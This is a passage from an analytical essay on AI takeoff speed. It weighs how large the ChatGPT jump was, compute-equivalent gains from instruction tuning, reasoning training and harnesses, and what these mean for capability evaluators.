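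| Codex earns less than $320 million a year after five annual doublings | Christiano | Probably much too low |
| General ability gains most of its power from the last gear | Yudkowsky | Plain requests started to work, but exam scores hardly changed |
| World output does not double in four years before the end | Yudkowsky | True so far, but Christiano's view also allows it |

Christiano has more entries because he made more claims that events could contradict. His predictions were good on the order of events but poor on money. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, and if even 2% of that came from programming, programming revenue had already exceeded his limit for Codex. Yudkowsky gains little from this miss because he had allowed for almost any outcome with Codex.

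The entry on world output does not yet test Yudkowsky's or Christiano's view, because they were arguing about something larger than a chatbot's effect on the economy.

A rough calculation shows how much ChatGPT should move somebody who was undecided. Someone who starts from Christiano's own estimate, a one in three chance of a fast takeoff, should move to 50% if an episode like ChatGPT is twice as likely under a fast takeoff as under a slow one. If it is only 1.2 times as likely, they should move to 38%. The lower ratio seems closer to the truth, because partial versions of ChatGPT came first and Christiano had expected the public to see progress in uneven steps.

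### Four measures of the jump

AI Impacts measures a jump by the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate. For ChatGPT and the models leading up to it, that number depends heavily on the metric.

| Measure | Change | Earlier trend | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | About level after tuning | Rising as models grew | None on most tests |
| Human preference | 301 Elo points, GPT-3 to InstructGPT | None for the same prompts | Perhaps two to four years, using substitutes |
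| OpenAI's revenue | About 200-fold from 2022 to 2024 | Too little data | Fast growth, no single jump |
| Users | 1.5 million to about 100 million | Two figures from one game | About three years, or 96 |

**Benchmark scores.** Tuning left the average scores of GPT-3 and GPT-4 almost unchanged, so the averages show no jump. GPT-3.5 did much better than GPT-3 on some datasets, but that gain came from a new base model released nearly two years later. Scores did jump on tests that give the model a plain question. On EfficientQA, GPT-3 scored 3%. Less than a year later, OpenAI's first instruction-tuned beta scored 33%. GPT-2 could not have scored below zero, so models had gained at most three points in the 16 months before GPT-3. At that rate, the next 30 points would have taken 13 years. But GPT-3 was tested on only 100 questions, and three more correct answers would reduce that to six years.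 A few-shot prompt would probably have reduced it much further.

Nobody had asked the same contractors to compare GPT-2 with GPT-3 on customers' requests, so there is no earlier trend in human preference, and any estimate of how many years of progress the gain represents has to use a rate from elsewhere. Contractors preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to an untuned one with 175 billion. If the two base models learned from the same amount of text, the larger one needed about 135 times as much computation, which is just over two years of growth at Davidson's rate of tenfold a year. Another rate comes from May 2024, when Patel suggested to Schulman that GPT-4's Elo score had risen by about 100 points since its release 14 months earlier, and Schulman said that most of the gain came from post-training. At that rate, the 301-point lead over GPT-3 would take three and a half years,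 and the 156-point lead over GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt would take less than two. These figures suggest a real gain, but much less than a decade's worth.

OpenAI started selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020 and expected just under $30 million in revenue for 2022, so there was little earlier revenue to compare later growth with. Its annualised revenue for 2024 was $6 billion. If revenue had doubled every year, as Christiano imagined for Codex, this 200-fold rise would have taken nearly eight years instead of two. But OpenAI had planned for revenue to grow about fivefold to just over $1 billion in 2024. At that rate, it would have reached $6 billion only about a year later than it did. OpenAI's sales also understate the earlier market, since Christiano wrote in January 2023 that applications built on language models were making hundreds of millions of dollars. Revenue grew unusually fast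 over several years but didn't jump all at once.

AI Dungeon had a million monthly users in August 2020 and 1.5 million by early 2021. If it had kept adding half a million users every six months, it would have taken about 98 more years to reach 100 million. ChatGPT reached that number about two years after early 2021, which was 96 years ahead of this trend. If the game's audience had instead kept growing by 50% every six months, it would have reached 100 million in just over five years, and ChatGPT would have been only about three years early. User numbers usually grow more like the second trend, at least at first, but two figures from one game can't support much confidence in either estimate.

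### Where the two sides still differ

The measures differ because they track different things, and the two sides don't agree on which matters for takeoff. Christiano defined takeoff by economic growth, so usefulness matters to him, but ChatGPT was too small to noticeably affect growth. Davidson cares about what AI could do once someone had adapted it. Yudkowsky is mainly worried about an AI system that can outthink people, which neither sales nor exam scores measure directly. If AI speeds up AI research, the models available inside the laboratories will matter most. OpenAI's researchers had GPT-4 before ChatGPT came out and knew how to write prompts, so ChatGPT was not the jump for them that it was for the public, except through the money it later brought in.

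The two sides also read the history of RLHF differently. Christiano's case for smooth progress depends on developers looking for the missing ingredient, and some were looking. In 2017, before the first GPT model, he had tried RLHF on an older kind of language model, but the results didn't look promising enough to scale up. He later said that most of the follow-up methods didn't work well on GPT-3. He had expected methods such as debate between AI systems to give interesting results on a smaller version of GPT-3, but his estimate of the model size needed was off by about two orders of magnitude.

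This supports the sudden side, because developers have no reason to add an ingredient early if it does nothing for weak models, and by the time it works, the rest of the system may be far ahead. But in this case, at most about a year's worth of unused ability can have built up between GPT-3's release and OpenAI's first tuned version, although the general public waited much longer.

It is also unclear whether a jump from a low base is evidence about jumps near human level. ChatGPT started from a model that most people couldn't use at all, and people still had to make up for what it lacked by checking its facts and deciding what to ask. Christiano told Patel that a long period in which people and AI complement each other would soften a takeoff. He also gave about even odds that a model the size of a hypothetical GPT-6 would need a great deal of extra work, such as collecting data and changing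 how people work, before it could do many jobs. If that's right, the last obstacles will be numerous and expensive to overcome, unlike the one that instruction tuning removed.

Davidson's formula supports the opposite conclusion. Raising the share of tasks that AI can do from 10% to 20% lifts the ceiling on output by about a quarter, but raising it from 80% to 90% quadruples the ceiling. The same small step could therefore matter far more when AI can already do most tasks than it did in 2022.

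Chess is a more encouraging precedent for gradualists. A program reached expert level in tournaments in 1978, but none beat the world champion in a match until 1997. Programs took nearly 20 years to cross the upper part of the human range, even though people were actively trying to automate the game. But chess programs could not help design their successors, and Davidson and Yudkowsky both expect that kind of feedback to matter most.

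## Whether another cheap step could unlock a comparable jump

Instruction tuning added less than 2% to the computation OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, and it made the model far easier to use. If other steps that need so little computation remain undiscovered, AI could improve abruptly again without a larger base model. Since 2022 researchers have found several ways to get better results from a finished model that take little computation compared with training the base model, such as training it to reason at length or running it inside better software. Some of these produced large gains on particular tests, but researchers disagree about whether they add abilities or only make existing ones easier to use.

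### Pricing a cheap step in training compute

Ten more points on a maths test and ten more points in a preference test are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put such gains on one scale by asking how much extra training would have achieved the same thing. Suppose a developer trains a model with an amount of computation C, and a cheap step then raises its score. If the developer would have needed an amount C′ to reach that score without the cheap step, then:

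compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the step did as much for this score as training with five times the computation.

InstructGPT has the largest gain in their survey. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 models of different sizes on the same amount of text, so the computation used in training was roughly proportional to model size. SFT improved contractors' ratings over those of GPT-3 with a good prompt, and by more than a 30-fold increase in size did. RLHF then improved the ratings by more than a 130-fold increase in size did. Multiplying 30 by 130 gives a compute-equivalent gain of at least 3,900. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Davidson assumed in his takeoff model, that is 3.6 years of progress.

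The figure is less impressive than it looks. Davidson and colleagues call it overly optimistic, because RLHF trains a model to score well on this kind of rating. A larger base model also tends to continue a request as if it were a document, instead of answering it. Making GPT-3 larger was therefore a poor way to raise this score, and almost any direct remedy would have looked like a huge improvement by comparison.

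| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, about 2 on others | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | Up to 10 times higher |
| Picking the best of 100 solutions with a second model | Over 26 on school maths | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
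| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on maths and facts, none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Software that lets a model plan, test and revise code | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 times higher |
| InstructGPT | Over 3,900 on preferences, none on many tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5 on some test, and some exceeded 20. At tenfold growth a year, those gains equal about eight and 16 months of progress. The individual numbers are rough. By OpenAI's figures, tuning InstructGPT cost five times what the table lists. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. They relied on results from the papers that introduced each technique, and the researchers who wrote those papers had reason to choose tests on which it did well. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate for step-by-step reasoning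 with newer models, the gain was much smaller.

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, called steps of this kind "unhobbling". He argued that models learn much in pretraining but are hobbled in simple ways that limit their practical value. His examples of unhobbling included RLHF, step-by-step reasoning, tools and software wrappers. He estimated that larger training runs and better algorithms would each multiply effective compute by about three a year, and he expected further unhobbling to turn chatbots into agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. He concluded from these trends that human-level AI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible".

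The word "unhobbling" implies that the model already has the ability and it only needs releasing. This was largely true of GPT-3's ability to follow simple instructions. It is less obviously true of reasoning, where post-training has changed most since he wrote.

### A thousand worked solutions

A reasoning model writes out its working at length, often with false starts and corrections, before it answers. OpenAI made the approach well known in 2024 with o1-preview but did not publish its method. Other researchers then tried to reproduce the result as cheaply as they could.

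For *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, chosen for difficulty, variety and quality. They used SFT to train Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these examples. To control how long the model reasoned, their software cut off reasoning that ran too long and made the model answer. If the model was about to stop early, the software added the word "Wait", and the model continued, sometimes correcting a mistake. The model beat o1-preview on competition maths by up to 27%. *LIMO* (2025), short for "Less is More for Reasoning", argued for similarly small training sets.

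Adding "Wait" raised the model's score from 50% to 57% on AIME24, the 2024 edition of a hard American school contest. The contest has only 30 problems, so the model answered just two more correctly. Most of the improvement must have come from the 1,000 examples.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the result to show that reasoning ability is latent in pretrained weights. The number of examples supports this view, as it did for LIMA, because 1,000 solutions are too few to teach competition maths. But Alibaba had already given the starting model extensive post-training, and the worked reasoning came from a stronger model. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), Google's Gemini wrote the original examples, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote those for a later version.

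Copying a reasoning model is therefore cheap, but this does not show that the first one was cheap to make. Somebody had to discover that it was worth training on long chains of reasoning that include corrections, and then build a model that could write them. InstructGPT did not need to learn from another model in this way, because people wrote its example answers. Davidson and colleagues point out that copying cannot improve the largest models, because no better model exists for them to learn from. Copying therefore helps other developers catch up but does not advance the most capable models.

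### New ability or more frequent success

Frontier developers train reasoning models mainly by reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. Nobody supplies the reasoning, so any new method has to come from the model's own attempts.

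It is puzzling how this training could teach a model to solve new problems. If the model never solves a problem, every attempt earns zero reward and there is nothing to reinforce. If it sometimes solves the problem, it already could, and training has only made success more frequent.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two cases with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. To estimate it, they drew n attempts at each problem, counted the c correct ones and averaged the following quantity over all the problems:

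pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose only wrong ones. If one of four attempts is correct and k is 2, three of the six possible pairs contain no correct answer, so pass@2 is 50%.

An invented example with two problems shows why k matters.

| Model | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
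|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model 13 times better at solving problems in a single attempt, but the model now solves half as many when given 256 attempts, because training removed the rare method that worked on problem B.

Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small base model, on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those problems and 821 new ones. The table shows the percentage solved.

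| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The model's first-attempt success rate on new problems nearly tripled, while the share it could solve within 256 attempts fell by five points. Most of the gain came early. Between steps 150 and 450, the score rose by 16 points on the training problems but only three on the new ones, so the later training mostly taught the model those particular problems.

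The base and trained models also solved almost the same problems. On AIME24, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. A model can reach the right answer by luck if it has enough attempts, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K, the base model had produced at least one solution with sound reasoning.

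They gave the base models no worked examples in the prompt, and they note that such models often write badly formatted or meaningless answers without examples. Part of the rise from 10% to 25% may therefore be the same improvement that instruction tuning brings, and adding examples to the prompt might have produced some of it.

Even if this training only makes rare successes common, it can matter a great deal to users. A student who asks for one answer gets a right one nearly three times as often, and she has little use for 256 answers if she can't tell which is correct. But a programmer with a good set of automatic tests can run all 256 attempts and keep one that passes. Whether the base model's 69% counts as latent capability therefore depends on whether answers can be checked easily.

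### Replies to Yue and colleagues

Some later results point the other way. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion parameters that writes specifications, which are exact statements of what a program should do. Its developers trained it first on examples and then with reinforcement learning. Given 256 attempts at each of about 300 problems, the final model solved 96.3% and the version before reinforcement learning solved 85.7%. The final model solved 33 problems that the earlier version did not, and missed only one that the earlier version solved. It also solved more problems with eight attempts at each than the earlier version did with 256.

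This is a counterexample to the claim that the starting model always catches up, at least within 256 attempts. But the earlier version was still narrowing the gap, from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, partly because the final model had almost no problems left to solve. The paper also cites a report by Liu and colleagues that prolonged reinforcement learning extends the range of solvable problems most where the starting model is weak. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much longer training would change their result.

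Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models, including one from a project on prolonged training, with their starting models, all of which already reasoned at length. Yang divided each gain into three parts. "Finishing" is the gain from reaching an answer before the length limit, "reliability" is the gain from being right more often once finished, and "reach" is the gain from solving problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the reverse.

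With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing more answers within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. The starting models often reached the limit while rechecking their earlier reasoning. On the problems where the trained models did better at 4,000 tokens, they scored 68% and the starting models scored 44%. The starting models scored 80% on these problems when Yang allowed them 64,000 tokens. Where the starting models already had enough tokens, greater reliability accounted for most of the gain.

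Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of maths and physics problems. The definition favours reinforcement learning, since a model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail eight times in a row about two thirds of the time. Yang examined 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and only five of these successes (3.5%) held up. The study is a preprint by a single researcher. Its main physics set left out problems that one of the starting models never solved, which limits how large reach could be, but a second set without this restriction served as a check.

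The results are easier to reconcile if the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the model has already learned. Yang's models had mostly learned reasoning from stronger models, so reinforcement learning had less to add. The model in *AuXSpec* was doing a specialised job that it had learned recently and imperfectly. Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's reasoning, unlike reinforcement learning, raised a small model's score at every k.

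Studies of what happens inside the models have not settled whether training gives them new abilities. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features, or patterns of activity, that made no measurable contribution to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end, and treats them as new abilities. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changed which answers the model gave but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. Both can be right, because they looked at different things. A new internal pattern may also be a new combination of old skills, which some people would call a new ability and others wouldn't.

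Reinforcement learning also works better on some base models than on others. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) notes that it has helped Meta's Llama models less than Alibaba's Qwen models, and that several studies stress the importance of "mid-training", an extra stage between pretraining and post-training. If so, the last step is cheap only because someone has already paid for the preparation, and a laboratory that adds the last step without that preparation will not get the jump.

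### One model and two harnesses

Software around a model can change its performance without any training. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. A program called a harness shows the model each position and passes its moves back to the game.

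OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company was surprised when its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Its engineers found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. The engineers kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long records instead of cutting them. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

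ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, then tried both approaches on OpenAI's next flagship model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the hidden reasoning and summarises long records. These scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons, so the table compares the harnesses at the same setting, with costs rounded to the nearest $1,000.

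| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,000 | 98.6% | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | $41,000 | 99.9% | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,000 | 98.0% | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | $50,000 | 96.7% | $23,000 |

The model's weights were the same in every row, so the difference comes from the harness. At low effort, the score is more than five times as high with the adapter. The adapter runs also cost less, whereas most of the wrappers Davidson and colleagues surveyed made each answer more expensive. Anyone who saw only the left half of the table would have badly underestimated what Astra could do.

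The gap between the two scores is weaker evidence that cheap software can unlock new ability. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and to work from summaries, and ChatGPT and its coding product Codex already run them that way. The adapter restored conditions that Astra had been trained for. Astra's users already had those conditions, so they gained nothing when ARC Prize published the second score. With GPT-3, the general public did not have the missing piece.

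Astra's lead over earlier models seems to come more from the new model than from the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. If the better settings had tripled Sol's score on the private games as they did on the public ones, Sol would have reached about 22%, still far below Astra.

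ARC Prize considers the Standard harness a fair test because it gives a model all the information it needs and lets the model decide what to write down. ARC Prize also says that Astra's result does not prove human-level general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real work.

### How much is left to find

One reason to expect fewer surprises is that developers now look hard for them. In 2020 OpenAI sold a base model almost unchanged after pretraining. Companies now routinely add instruction tuning, reasoning, tools and memory. A low score on a puzzle game was enough to make OpenAI's engineers search for a fault in the settings.

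The sooner developers discover a technique, the less unused ability can build up. Suppose a technique starts to work on models of a certain size, and its benefit then grows in proportion to effective compute, which increases tenfold a year. If developers find it after two months, the gain is about 1.5-fold. After one year it is tenfold, and after three years a thousandfold. Real techniques won't follow this rule exactly, but it shows why the same discovery could cause a jump in a neglected field and make little difference in one where thousands of people are trying things.

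Some improvements can also happen only once. Davidson and colleagues cite taking the most common answer from many attempts, an obvious idea that later methods may not improve on much. They also suspect that combining several techniques on the same task yields less than the product of their separate gains. InstructGPT's gain of 3,900 came from fixing a model that often failed to attempt the task, and a model that already answers nearly every request has no fault that large left to fix.

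The opposing case is that each larger base model makes new improvements possible. Davidson and colleagues observed that large models often benefit more from these techniques than small ones do. For instance, small models struggled to learn to use tools, and FLAN's tuning helped only the larger models. A method that researchers abandoned on last year's models might work on next year's, so researchers can search constantly and still be surprised.

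Yue and colleagues' results suggest that even small models have plenty of room to improve. They tested six popular reinforcement learning algorithms, and with each one, the trained model's success rate on its first attempt was more than 40 points below the base model's success rate within 256 attempts. Perhaps no method that takes little compute can close that gap, since the base model cannot identify which of its 256 answers is right. But the six algorithms performed similarly, which hints at a shared limitation that a different approach might avoid.

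People also keep giving models new kinds of task, on which performance starts near zero. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, just as GPT-3 had scored only 3% on one set of plainly worded questions. A score that low could come from a lack of ability or from one removable fault, and we can't tell which from the score alone. Undiscovered faults of this kind are most likely today in long tasks, where a model must remember what it has done and recover from mistakes.

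Developers are constantly searching for improvements, which makes another general jump like instruction tuning less likely, because they would soon find a fault that affected almost every request. Their searching does less to reduce the chance of a jump on a particular kind of work, especially one that few developers are testing. Such a jump could still have wide effects if that work were AI research.

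### Estimating what a better method would bring out

Evaluators who test whether a model is dangerous face this problem. If they report that a model can't help with a cyberattack, and a user later finds a prompt or harness that enables it to, the report was wrong from the day it appeared. Davidson and colleagues advised evaluators to test with the best techniques available, treat the result as a lower bound, and leave a safety buffer by acting before a model reaches the level that would cause concern. In 2023, for example, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts. This is a sensible precaution, because someone who can try 22 times at that rate has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

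Work from 2026 tightens the lower bound. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses, which shows how much a score depends on the harness. OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings its own products use. This is good advice for any evaluator, though a company has more reason to press it when low scores make its model look weak than when they make it look safe.

Yang recommends comparing a reasoning model with its starting model only at a length limit at least as high as the one used in training. The same precaution applies to tests for dangerous capabilities, since a limit of 4,000 tokens hid nearly half of what some starting models could do on the problems Yang selected. Evaluators can also vary the number of attempts. Even one success in 256 tries is a warning that further training could make the model succeed routinely, as it did for Qwen2.5-7B.

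Another approach, suggested by Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure of task complexity, is to plot the best score against the amount of added information. If the score is still climbing steeply when an evaluator runs out of time or money, a more determined user will probably score higher. A flat curve is more reassuring, but only about the methods the evaluator tried.

Evaluators can use the compute-equivalent gain to choose the size of the buffer. Suppose a model scores 40% on a test of dangerous skills, and scores on this test have risen by ten points with each tenfold increase in training computation. If evaluators think someone may later find techniques with a gain of 20, they should plan for a score of 53%. If they assume a gain of 3,900, like InstructGPT's on preferences, they should plan for 76%. Experiments on today's model can't show which gain to assume, because the gain would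 come from techniques that nobody has invented yet.
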